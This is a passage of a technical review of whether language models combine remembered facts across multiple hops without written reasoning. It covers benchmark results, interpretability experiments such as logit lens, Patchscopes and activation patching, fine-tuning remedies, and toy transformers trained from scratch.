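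Filler, such as counting, doesn't help on every task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which reports a run from September 7, 2026, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning. Counting to 500 raised the model's score on competition mathematics from 77% to 89%, but counting to ten lowered its score on 106 numerical questions about strategic scheming by 14 points.

### Up to six hops

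Longer chains are hard to build by hand. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) generated them for *ImplicitHop* in October 2026 by moving at random between popular Wikidata items through 30 relations that each have a single answer, such as a film's director or a person's father. They kept 200 chains of each length from one to six, and used a chain to test a model's memory only if the model could answer a direct question about every fact in it. The main results cover three open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with reasoning turned off.

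The researchers also put the facts in the prompt, with an invented name for every item so that the model could not rely on memory. They added sixteen other chains with the same relations as decoys. In a third version, the facts and decoys appeared in the prompt under their real names, so the model could use both the prompt and its memory.

| Where the facts were | Two hops | Six hops |
|---|---|---|
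| In the weights only | 37–64% | 2–6% |
| In the prompt only, with invented names | 100% | 4–29% |
| In both, with real names | not stated | 36–71% |

The ranges cover the three models. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, none scored above 12% on questions with four or more hops. With the facts in the prompt, all three scored at least 94% on questions with up to three hops.

At six hops, the score with the facts in both memory and the prompt was higher than the scores from memory alone and from the prompt alone added together. The best scores from memory alone and from the prompt alone sum to 35%, and the worst score with both was 36%. A test with invented names in the prompt can therefore underestimate how well a model will use a document about things it knows. Familiar names may let a model skip steps, or recover when it loses its place in the prompt.

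Success with facts in the prompt also depends on how the task presents them. In another of Detkov and colleagues' tests, the prompt listed the links in a random network of 50 to 60 points, each labelled with two letters. The three models could nearly always name a neighbour of a given point, but they could name a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. This task is harder than following one chain because there is no named relation to follow at each step and the model must also check that no shorter route exists. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how well models handle syllogisms.

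The scores from memory at two hops may be too high, because the researchers did not search training text for items that appear together. They removed a chain if Wikidata directly links two items that aren't neighbours in it, or if a later item appears in the name of an earlier one. One of their examples is "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" Wikidata may not link *Jaws* to 1946, but many articles about Steven Spielberg mention both.

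The scores for long chains from memory may already be out of date for the strongest models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* includes a lookup task of up to ten hops, on which GPT-6 Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly with no hidden reasoning tokens. It is unclear from the description whether the prompt supplied the facts, so the result can't be compared with *ImplicitHop*'s scores from memory. But it is a reason not to treat three or four hops as a limit for language models in general.

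### What the decline with length implies

A chain of *k* facts requires *k* − 1 combinations. If each one succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole chain right is

P(*k*) = *p*^(*k* − 1).

A two-hop question requires one combination, so the two-hop scores in *ImplicitHop* give values of *p* from 0.37 to 0.64. Four hops require three combinations, so the predicted scores range from 0.37³, or 5%, to 0.64³, or 26%. The highest measured score was 12%, so the model that scored 64% at two hops did worse than predicted. Its two further combinations must each have succeeded at most 43% of the time on average, since 0.64 × 0.43² is about 0.12.

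At six hops, the predicted scores range from 0.7% to 11%, and the models scored 2% to 6%. The lowest score is now above the prediction for the weakest model. A few lucky guesses would be enough to explain that, because 2% of 200 questions is four correct answers.

Greenblatt's dataset allows the same calculation for three hops, where the prediction is simply the two-hop score squared.

| Model | Two hops | Predicted for three | Measured for three |
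|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, with padding | 60% | 36% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without padding | 46% | 21% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4, with padding | 31% | 10% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4, without padding | 17% | 3% | 5% |

The match is surprisingly good, and guessing can explain the excess in the last row. But for four hops with padding, the formula predicts 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and the model scored near chance. Something other than a steady rate of failure must cause the drop between three hops and four.

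The formula doesn't account for a model's fixed number of layers. Each lookup uses some of them, so too few may be left for a fourth, however reliable the earlier lookups were. In *ImplicitHop*, with the facts in the prompt, Kimi scored 99% at three hops, 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. If the risk of failure were the same at every step, each score would be the same fraction of the one before. Instead, the fractions fell from 0.82 to 0.72 to 0.50, which fits the idea that the model runs short of layers.

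*Omanic* (2026), a benchmark that breaks multi-hop questions into their separate steps, also found that errors became more frequent towards the end of a chain, even when models wrote out their reasoning. A model that writes out its steps runs through all its layers again for each word, so a shortage of layers can't be the only cause. Another cause is that an early mistake carries into every later step.

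The formula also ignores differences between facts, which have the opposite effect and can raise scores on longer chains above its prediction. Suppose that half of all combinations are easy and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half are hard and succeed 5% of the time. The two-hop average is 42.5%, so the formula predicts 8% for four hops. But if each chain contains only one kind of combination, the easy chains succeed 51% of the time and the hard ones almost never, for an average of about 26%. Because of this effect, scores that fall faster than the formula predicts are stronger evidence of a limit on depth.

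Shortcuts also complicate the comparison because they are more likely in short chains, where the two ends are closely related and more documents mention both. Part of the drop from two hops to four in *ImplicitHop* may therefore come from the loss of shortcuts, and the true *p* may be lower than 0.64. If *p* were 0.49, the formula would give 12% at four hops even with no limit on depth. The Wikidata filter isn't strict enough to rule this out.

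The number of hops a model can take without writing them out matters even when it is allowed to write out its reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that can take two hops per written step could, in principle, reason twice as deep in the same number of written steps as a model that takes only one.

### Why the datasets disagree

Published two-hop scores for real facts range from about 6% to 85%, partly because the studies test different models. Gemini 3 Pro came out about a year and a half after GPT-4o, and it had solved examples and padding to help it. The studies also differ in which questions they count. Yang et al. and Detkov et al. include only questions whose facts the model knows, while Greenblatt includes all questions. The looser check for shortcuts in *ImplicitHop* probably raises its scores too.

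None of this explains the difference between countries and years, because Yang and colleagues found it within one test, using the same models and filters. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain it either, because the models had to answer both single-fact questions correctly, and they did well with years once they could write them down.

Yang and colleagues speculate that training text combines facts about countries more often, which gives models more practice at using a country as a bridge between facts. This explanation fits Feng and colleagues' experiment with cities and animals, where practice with one group of people helped OLMo draw conclusions about another group linked to the same cities.

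Years may also be poor cues, because a year appears in documents on every topic, and the winner of a particular prize is one of thousands of things associated with it. People write about countries at length, by contrast, and a country's anthem is one of a fairly small number of standard facts about it.

However, the test can't separate the effect of the bridge from the effect of the second fact. When the bridge is a country, the questions ask for an anthem, a numerical country code or a founding year. When it is a year, they ask for a prizewinner, a host city, a host country or a political leader. Anthems may be easier to retrieve than prizewinners when the cue is weak. Testing this would require asking for the same kind of answer through both kinds of bridge.

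Greenblatt's questions are closer to the hard kind, since most of their bridges are numbers and many of those numbers become years. GPT-4's 9.7% on them is in line with the 5% to 7% that the best models of 2024 scored on year questions. Easy questions are therefore unlikely to explain Gemini 3 Pro's 60%.

The choice of facts still affects how models compare. When Greenblatt kept only questions about elements and the order in which states joined the union, which seemed more familiar, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, cutting Gemini 3 Pro's lead from 29 points to one. Gemini 3 Pro may have fallen because it is unusually good at remembering who won awards.

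Categories such as *mammal* probably resemble countries more than years, because there are relatively few of them, many things belong to each, and people often write about a member and its category's properties together. This suggests that models should make inferences about real categories fairly easily, but it also makes those inferences very hard to test. A filter that removed every pair found in the same document would leave almost nothing about dogs and warm blood. Real facts can test deduction through unlikely combinations, such as a composer's birth year and a chemistry prize, but tests of property inheritance still need invented creatures.

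## Finding where in the network the chain breaks

Different failures can produce the same wrong answer to a two-hop question, so researchers examine the model's internal states to tell them apart. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model might never identify the state as Texas. It might identify Texas too late for the remaining layers to find the capital, or it might represent Texas in a form that those layers can't use.

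### Reading and replacing internal states

The simplest tool is the logit lens. To predict the next token, a transformer rescales its last layer's state, multiplies it by a fixed matrix and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The logit lens does the same with the state *x* from an earlier layer:

probabilities = softmax(LayerNorm(*x*) × *W*).

LayerNorm rescales the internal state, *W* has one column for each token in the vocabulary and produces a score for each, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "Texas" gets a high probability at the word "Dallas" in layer 15, the internal state there already contains something that would lead the model to write "Texas".

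A low probability is harder to interpret, because a middle layer may encode Texas differently from the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The logit lens also shows only single tokens, so a tester looking for "Stevie Wonder" can only look for the first token of the name.

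Patchscopes avoids both problems by having the model turn the state into a phrase. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used it in these steps:

1. Run the model on the question and copy its internal state at one word and one layer.
2. Run the model on another prompt, a list of names with short descriptions. It starts "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" and ends with a bare "x".
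3. Replace the state at "x" with the copied one and let the model continue the text.

If the model continues by describing Texas, the copied state probably contained information about Texas. But the second run passes that state through more layers, which might derive Texas even if the state represented only Dallas.

These tools can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests that by changing a state and watching the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, compared three runs. The clean run used the original question, and the corrupted run added random noise to the representation of its subject, such as "Dallas". The patched run used the original question again but replaced one internal state with its noisy counterpart. The effect of that state is then

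effect = P(right answer in the clean run) − P(right answer in the patched run).

If adding noise to an internal state lowers the probability of "Austin" from 80% to 30%, the effect is 50 percentage points, and the answer depends heavily on that state. But noise can disrupt the network in many ways, so a more specific test is to insert the internal state from a question about Oakland, which should change the answer to "Sacramento".

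### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the Dallas question through Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that is easier to interpret and is made of 30 million "features". Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognizable idea, such as Texas. They then calculated how the active features affected one another and grouped those with related meanings.

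In the substitute model, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features and features for "capital" together activated features that made "Austin" the likely next word. The researchers then checked this path in the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other US states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

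They also replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the model's processing of the same question asked about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer, since the question still contained "Dallas". The model also had such a link, which worked alongside the two-step route.

The bridge also affects the answer in Llama 3.1 8B. *ADAG* (2026) describes a similar experiment on that model, in which altering a group of features for Dallas and Texas lowered the probability of "Austin" to 53%. Altering a group associated with the first tokens of capital cities instead made "Texas" the most likely answer, at 93%, which is the typical two-hop mistake of answering with the bridge.

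*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) extends the test to 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the bridge and half with a country. An automated procedure found a group of features for the bridge in 97 of them. Suppressing these features made the right answer less likely, and doubling their strength made it more likely, even on questions the model had got wrong. In some failures, then, the bridge seems to be present in the model but to have too little influence on the answer.

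The Dallas experiment is good evidence that a model can take two steps internally, but it doesn't show how often models do so. Questions about capitals are easy. Dallas, Texas and Austin appear together in many documents, and models combine facts much better when the bridge is a country than when it is a year. Lindsey and colleagues also say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those.

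### The early account of a bridge that comes too late

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (February 2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for each hop separately in three Llama 2 models. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder.

To test the first hop, the researchers used the logit lens to measure the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" at the end of the song title "Superstition". They then changed the song to "Thriller", which has a different singer. A model that looks up the singer should give "Stevie" a higher probability after "Superstition" than after "Thriller". At the best layer, this happened for 71% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 50% by chance.

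To test the second hop, they nudged the internal state in the direction that made "Stevie" more probable. If the model uses the bridge, its predictions should then become more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured the similarity with a consistency score:

consistency = −½ H(*p*₂, *p*₁) − ½ H(*p*₁, *p*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the model's predictions for the one-hop and two-hop prompts, and H is the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one set of predictions matches another. The nudge raised consistency for 64% of prompts in the smallest model, 65% in the middle one and 61% in the largest. Evidence for the first hop therefore grew with model size, while evidence for the second did not.

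The result varied widely with the kind of fact. When the prompt identified a country by its anthem and asked for its president, the nudge raised consistency in 82% to 89% of cases. The method may underestimate the second hop, because it pushes the model towards writing "Stevie", which may not be the form in which later layers use the singer's identity.

Four months later, Biran and colleagues compared right and wrong answers. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and excluded prompts that the models could answer with part of the information missing. For the wrong answers, they kept only cases where the model knew both facts. One prompt was the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine".

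Patchscopes found the bridge at the end of the first description, here the word "Imagine", in 41% to 78% of cases. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared there in layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly, and the final answer first appeared at the end of the prompt in about layer 14. When the model failed, the averages were layer 12 for the bridge and layer 17 for the answer. Biran and colleagues concluded that the early layers find the bridge and later layers use it, and that if the bridge appears too late, the remaining layers may not contain the second fact.

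They tested this with back-patching. They copied a state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again and inserted the state at the same word in an earlier layer. This lets the model reuse layers that the computation has already passed. For 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the word, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

These percentages are upper limits on what back-patching could achieve, because the researchers counted a success if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, and some might work by luck. The bridge also didn't always appear later in the failures than in the successes. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier. A late bridge probably explains some failed two-hop questions, but not all.

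### Longer chains and the order of layers

If the model can't compute each hop until it has finished the one before, the answer to a longer chain should appear in later layers. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues tested this with Patchscopes on chains of two to four facts. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and Llama 3 8B, starting with questions where the model correctly answered both the full chain and every single fact in it. The table gives the average layer in which each item first appeared in Llama 3 8B.

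| Facts in the chain | First bridge, at the subject | Final answer, at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 |

With two facts, the bridge appeared in an earlier layer than the final answer, as Biran and colleagues had found, but with four, the answer appeared before even the first bridge. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They propose that the early layers bring up many likely items at once, including possible answers suggested by the wording of the question, and that attention in the later layers selects among them.

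An early answer could be a good guess, because a model can get the chain and its single facts right and still use a shortcut. The researchers connect the early signal with shortcuts, comparing it to intuition that can influence an answer without being part of the step-by-step reasoning. Their patching results fit this. In GPT-J, noise in the early layers at the end of the question did more damage than noise at the subject, especially on longer chains. In Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, noise at the subject mattered much more.

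The evidence for four-fact chains is also limited, because GPT-J answered only 42 of them correctly. On average, the first bridge still came before the final answer (layer 5.4 versus layer 9.5). The results do not contradict the two-hop account, but they weaken the idea that every extra hop uses a fixed number of layers, which was one possible explanation for why scores fall so steeply beyond three hops.

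### Facts that a model remembers but can't use

These experiments mostly used facts from a model's original training. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, studied facts added by fine-tuning. They took these facts from biomedical and academic databases and checked that the models could recall at most about 6% of them before fine-tuning. For example, they taught a model that the embryo expresses the gene IGFBP3 and, separately, that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. They then asked the model which drug targets genes expressed in the embryo.

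After training, Qwen2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of the biomedical facts but answered only 12.4% of the two-hop questions. The researchers then used a method they call self-patching, which moves the internal state at the first item, such as "embryo", from one layer to another within the same question. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to 50.4%. On the academic facts, it rose from 6.8% to 31.0%.

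Self-patching adds no information about the answer, so these gains suggest that the model had stored something useful in the wrong place. Inserting a state from an unrelated fact also raised the biomedical score, to 19.4%, so some of the improvement came merely from disturbing the network. As with back-patching, the result is an upper limit because it comes from choosing the best layers.

Moving a state from an early or late layer into a middle one helped most. If the bridge's late arrival were the only problem, moving a state from an early layer shouldn't help. The information seems to be present in both early and late layers but missing from the middle layers, where the model combines facts.

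Dai and colleagues repeated the test throughout training. Before the model had memorized the facts, moving states rarely helped. Once it had, some moves produced the right answer even though the model still failed without them. In one example, more and more moves worked as training continued, until the model answered correctly without any. In another, this progress stopped before the model could do so. They suggest that once the model answers the training questions almost perfectly, the loss is too small to change the weights much further.

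They therefore added a term to the loss that pulls a middle layer's state towards a later layer's:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × ‖*h*(middle) − *h*(late)‖² ÷ ‖*h*(late)‖².

Here, *h* is the state at the first item, the double bars denote the length of a vector, and *λ* sets the weight of the new term. Adding the term nearly doubled two-hop accuracy in two small Qwen2.5 models and raised it by about a fifth in two Llama 3.2 models, without harming recall of the taught facts.

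A model can also retrieve both facts and still fail to combine them. Brauer and colleagues found this in DeepSeek V3. When the model added two remembered numbers incorrectly, the logit lens showed both numbers at the filler positions but not their sum.

### When a new fact supplies the bridge

In November 2026, Shi argued that the failure comes from the form in which fine-tuning stores a fact. Most of the evidence comes from MQuAKE, a benchmark that replaces real facts with false ones and tests models on questions that depend on the change. In one case, the model learns that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia and must then name the official language of her country of citizenship.

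Accuracy depends heavily on where the new fact falls in the chain. If it comes last, the answer is the word the model practised writing during fine-tuning, and models given plain fine-tuning answered 81% to 89% of these questions correctly. If the new fact supplies the bridge, as it does for Lipnitskaya, the model has to use Latvia to find something else. On 213 such questions, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each scored about 30% after plain fine-tuning. When asked for Lipnitskaya's official language, for example, the fine-tuned model answered "Latvia".

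Shi first looked for the layers in which an unmodified model uses the bridge. Shi had the model read a country's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan", and copied its internal state at the name. Shi then inserted that state at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of [person]". In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, inserting it between layers 2 and 10 raised accuracy on the second hop from 6% to as much as 20%. Accuracy was 34% when the prompt named the country outright. Inserting the state in late layers didn't help.

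Shi blocked attention to the bridge from a chosen layer onwards to find where the model stops using it. Blocking from layer 24 left 99% of the correct answers intact. Blocking from early layers removed only 40% to 48% of them across the three models. Where the answers survived, the models may have taken shortcuts or already passed on the needed information before the block began.

Fine-tuning hardly changed the bridge in the layers that mattered. At layer 24, Shi compared the state at the end of the description with the states for the old and new items (countries, for example). The description's final state was closer to the new item in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and in only 38% afterwards, even though the model could then state the new fact correctly when asked directly.

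Shi then replaced only this state with the one the original model has when it reads the new item's name. Accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B rose from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. It rose to 35–45% in Llama 3 8B and 45–51% in Qwen3-8B. Inserting the state for the old item or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy. The rest of the network could therefore often complete the second hop once it had a usable representation of the bridge item.

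### Training the model to represent the bridge

Shi's remedy, called Legible, builds this repair into fine-tuning. Suppose *h* is the model's state at the end of "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and *e* is the original model's state when it reads "Latvia" in "This is about Latvia". Both come from the layer where the model finishes using the bridge. The added term is

read loss = ‖*h* − *e*‖² ÷ ‖*e*‖².

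It is zero when the two states are identical. Pulling *h* towards "Latvia" could also change the model's answers about other people's citizenship, so a second term covers three other people:

keep loss = average of ‖*h*′ − *h*₀′‖² ÷ ‖*h*₀′‖²,

where *h*′ is the state for another person's country and *h*₀′ is what it was before fine-tuning. The full objective is

total loss = ordinary loss + *w* × (read loss + keep loss),

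with *w* set to 3. The training includes no two-hop questions.

The table gives accuracy on the 213 questions where the new fact supplies the bridge. The first row gives the unmodified models' accuracy on the same chains with their original facts.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Fine-tuning with added practice questions (CaKE) | 27% | 34% | 31% |
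| Matching a middle layer to a late one (Dai and colleagues) | 23% | 11% | 25% |
| Legible | 71% | 62% | 63% |

Dai and colleagues' method did worse than plain fine-tuning here, although it had helped in their own tests. An important difference is that they taught the model both facts, whereas Shi taught one and relied on the model's existing knowledge for the other. Dai and colleagues' method also adjusts the state at the first item, not at the phrase that describes the bridge.

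Shi counted an answer as right if the expected word appeared in the response to either of two wordings of the question. Under a stricter rule, which rejected answers that also named the bridge or the old answer, Qwen2.5-7B scored 50% with Legible, 15% with plain fine-tuning and 35% with its own facts. These scores are lower than under the first rule, but their order is the same.

The comparison with facts from the model's original training may still be unfair, because the unmodified model often writes out its reasoning before answering and the main test allowed only ten tokens. Shi reduced this problem in another experiment by giving every version of Qwen2.5-7B four examples of direct answers. Using Legible to retrain the model on a fact it had already learned raised its score on new two-hop questions involving that fact from 75% to 89%, while plain fine-tuning on the same text lowered it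 to 57%. Some facts from original training therefore also seem to be stored in a form that is hard to combine with other facts.

To check whether the form of the bridge was responsible, Shi changed only the target *e*. Accuracy across the three models was 22% to 23% when the target was the direction that makes the model write the new word, and 25% to 27% when it was the list of numbers that encodes the word as input. The bridge therefore has to resemble the state that the model forms after reading the word and processing it through many layers, and making it more like the word "Latvia" is not enough. This also helps explain why the two bridge losses tried by Balesni, Korbak and Evans had so little effect, since one used the output word as its target and the other used the input word.

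On their test with fictional people and real things, Legible scored 49% with Llama 3 8B and 41% with Qwen2.5-7B, while plain fine-tuning scored 17% and 11%. The models had scored 8% and 9% before learning about the fictional people, presumably by guessing, so plain fine-tuning barely helped Qwen2.5-7B.

Teaching Qwen2.5-7B one new fact with Legible, such as one person's citizenship, could damage what it knew about other people's citizenship. The model still gave the right answer for 66% of the facts it had known about other subjects of the same relation, compared with 42% after plain fine-tuning. Adding more people to the keep loss reduced the damage. The benefit also shrank when Shi retrained the model on 213 known facts together. The score on new two-hop questions then rose from 75% to 81%, rather than to 89%.

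### Bridges that are new to the model

In Shi's main experiments, the bridge was something the model had already learned about, such as Latvia. The original model's state for "Latvia" gives later layers access to the country's language and capital, so copying that state makes those facts available. In the tests with invented couples, the original model has learned nothing about Hay, the spouse whose birthplace it has to find, so its state after the text "This is about Hay" can't help it reach the city. Shi's result therefore may not explain why models fail completely when both facts are invented.

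One could instead teach the model Hay's birthplace first and then copy its new state for "Hay", but that would work only if later layers had learned to get from that state to the city. The small transformers of Zhang and colleagues failed at that step. The experiments by Dai and colleagues are closer to the case of the invented couples because they taught both facts, but the genes and drugs were real, and a model may have known other things about them. Even with the best choice of layers, Qwen2.5-7B got about half of the biomedical questions wrong.

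Legible trains the state at the end of phrases like "the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship", where the model can represent Latvia. Property inheritance poses a further difficulty because "Are gruds rony?" contains no phrase that stands for abmes. One could train the state at "gruds" to match the state for "abmes", but the model might then lose what distinguishes gruds from other abmes, such as plims. It would conclude that gruds are rony, but it might also conclude that plims bark.

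## Training models from scratch to see when they learn to combine facts

Shi's and Dai's experiments started from models already trained on a large part of the internet. When such a model fails to combine two facts, it is hard to tell what its training lacked, because nobody knows how often the training text combined those facts or similar ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on an invented world. The world is a graph in which each point is an entity and each arrow is a fact. The model is trained only on the facts and a chosen sample of two-hop conclusions, so the researchers know whether a given fact was ever used in an inference in the training data.

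Most later studies adapt the design in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). Its main graph has 2,000 entities and 200 kinds of relation. Each entity has 20 relations to randomly chosen entities, which makes 40,000 facts. Because every entity and relation is a single made-up token and the links are random, neither names nor similarities between entities help to predict the answer.

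### Four kinds of two-hop question

Call a fact practised if at least one training example combines it with another fact, and unpractised if the model has only seen it alone. A toy graph with six facts is enough to show why the difference matters:

- Ann's teacher is Bo.
- Amy's teacher is Bo.
- Abe's teacher is Bo.
- Bo's boss is Cy.
- Bo's cook is Eve.
- Bo's doctor is Di.

The training data also contains two conclusions: the boss of Amy's teacher is Cy, and the cook of Ann's teacher is Eve. Together they use four of the facts. The facts about Abe's teacher and Bo's doctor remain unpractised. That leaves four kinds of new question, which Zhang and colleagues label with I for a practised fact and O for an unpractised one:

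| Question | First fact | Second fact | Label | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the boss of Ann's teacher? | Practised | Practised | II | Cy |
| Who is the boss of Abe's teacher? | Unpractised | Practised | OI | Cy |
| Who is the doctor of Ann's teacher? | Practised | Unpractised | IO | Di |
| Who is the doctor of Abe's teacher? | Unpractised | Unpractised | OO | Di |

A person who knew the six facts would find all four questions equally easy. A transformer doesn't.

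### Generalization long after memorization

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts and on 273,600 conclusions drawn from 38,000 of them, or 7.2 conclusions per fact used. They left the other 5% of the facts out of the training conclusions. After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new combinations of the 38,000 facts had not risen above 9.2%. When training went on for about 50 times as long, this accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

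At first, the model mostly memorized each conclusion separately, linking "Amy, teacher, boss" directly to "Cy". Later, its lower layers looked up the bridge, Bo, and its upper layers used Bo to look up the answer. Wang and colleagues argue that the two-step method eventually replaces memorization because it stores less. Memorizing everything takes 313,600 items: 40,000 facts plus 273,600 conclusions. The two-step method takes at most 80,000, because it needs the 40,000 facts in the lower layers and no more than a second copy of each in the upper layers. Training also included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and so favours the method that stores less. As this account predicts, the model switched methods sooner when weight decay was stronger.

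Models also learned to combine facts earlier when there were more conclusions per fact, since this makes memorizing less efficient. With 18 conclusions per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished learning the training data. Using a larger graph with the same number of conclusions per fact did not make models learn this earlier.

On questions that combined two unpractised facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million training steps. The need for a second copy also explains this result. Training gives the upper layers a copy of a fact only if some conclusion uses that fact as its second step. The model can still work out that Abe's teacher is Bo, but its upper layers have no copy of the fact about Bo's doctor.

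The same kind of model could compare two entities, for example by age, even with unpractised facts, because it can look up both ages directly from the question. One copy of each fact in the lower layers is therefore enough, and the upper layers only have to compare the ages. Similarly, on real facts, Claude Opus 4.5 could usually add two remembered numbers but could rarely use the sum to look up an element.

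In a harder version of the comparison task, the small transformer had to compare entities whose ages the training data implied through other comparisons but never stated. After long training, it scored 99.3%. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the relevant facts in the prompt, scored between 11% and 37%, while guessing would score 33%. This is a rare case where facts in the weights were more useful than facts in the prompt, but the small transformer had trained on nothing else and the other two models are now old.

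### The second fact decides

Wang and colleagues tested questions in which both facts were practised or neither was. Zhang and colleagues added the two mixed cases. They used a graph of the same size and the same ratio of 7.2 conclusions per practised fact. Their ordinary transformer learned to answer II questions perfectly and later improved on OI questions. It stayed near chance on IO and OO questions however long they trained it. In the toy graph, such a model could learn to name the boss of Abe's teacher but not the doctor of Ann's teacher.

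To explain the successes, they examined layer 5, where the logit lens showed that the model had identified the bridge. They used activation patching to test whether the model represents Bo the same way whichever pupil the question names. For a question about Amy's teacher, they replaced the state for Bo with the one the model forms when it reads about Ann's teacher. If the two states are interchangeable, the model should still answer Cy.

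Early in training, the replacement usually made the answer wrong. States taken from practised facts began to work at about the time accuracy on II questions rose. States taken from unpractised facts, such as the one about Abe, began to work later, when accuracy on OI questions rose. This matching order is good evidence that a consistent representation of the bridge matters, although two abilities can improve together for other reasons.

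To explain the failures, Zhang and colleagues examined what the upper layers do with a single fact. Given "Bo's doctor", the lower layers already produce Di, and the upper layers only have to turn that state into an output. A linear formula could predict the last layer's state from the layer-5 state almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. Learning that Bo's doctor is Di therefore teaches the upper layers to pass on "Di", but not to find Di when starting from Bo.

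The linear formula describes what the upper layers do, but it doesn't show what they can't do. To test the explanation directly, the researchers took the finished model and trained only layers 5 and above on the unpractised facts, feeding them internal states instead of tokens. Accuracy on IO and OO questions rose substantially, even though this extra training included no two-hop questions.

The same pattern fits several results from pretrained models. Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine an invented person's favourite language with a real fact about Scala. This is an OI case, because ordinary text has probably combined facts about Scala with other facts many times. The questions about invented couples were OO cases, because the 450 demonstrations combined only facts about the demonstration couples. Even for those facts, the demonstrations gave little practice, with one conclusion for every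 two facts. The pattern also supports Yang and colleagues' suggestion that countries are better bridges than years because models have had more practice with them.

### Running the same layers twice

If the upper layers lack a copy of a fact, they could share the copy in the lower layers. A looped transformer does this by running the same stack of layers more than once:

*H*₁ = *f*(*H*₀), *H*₂ = *f*(*H*₁).

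Here, *H*₀ is the list of input embeddings (the numbers that encode each token), *f* is the whole stack of layers, and the model computes its answer from *H*₂. The first loop can find Bo. The second starts at the bottom layer with Bo in its input, so it can use facts stored in any layer. Written reasoning has the same advantage, but a looped model doesn't have to turn Bo into a word.

Wang and colleagues had already tried a version of this, in which the top four layers shared their weights with the bottom four. The model then began to combine unpractised facts, though much more slowly than practised ones. Zhang and colleagues did the same with two transformer designs and tested all four kinds of question, using both made-up symbols and sentences from Wikidata. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

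| Looped model and data | II | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 100 | 97 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama-style, symbols | 100 | 99 | 83 | 54 |
| GPT-style, sentences | 100 | 98 | 79 | 66 |
| Llama-style, sentences | 99 | 98 | 74 | 62 |

Sharing weights also changed how the model represented the bridge. In the looped model, the layer-5 state for the bridge had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the state that layer 1 produces when the input is the bridge's name. In the ordinary model, the similarity was about zero.

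In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a four-layer stack. Ordinary four-layer and eight-layer models failed on unpractised facts, while a model with two loops succeeded after about 7,000 passes through the training data and one with four loops after about 2,000. The looped model first memorized its training data, then learned to combine practised facts in new ways, and finally learned to combine unpractised ones.

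### When a plain loop fails

Fu, Guo and colleagues (July 2026) ran a harder test in *DiscoLoop* and got a much worse result. They used two separate graphs, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts. They trained a looped model on all the facts from both graphs and on 10,000 conclusions from the first graph only. The model answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about the first graph but only 8.3% of those about the second.

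The model has never used any entity in the separate graph as a bridge, so it lacks help that the earlier design provided. When researchers leave 5% of the facts unpractised at random, an entity with 20 relations keeps about 19 practised ones. Even if the model has never used the fact about Bo's doctor in a combination, it has often used Bo as a bridge.

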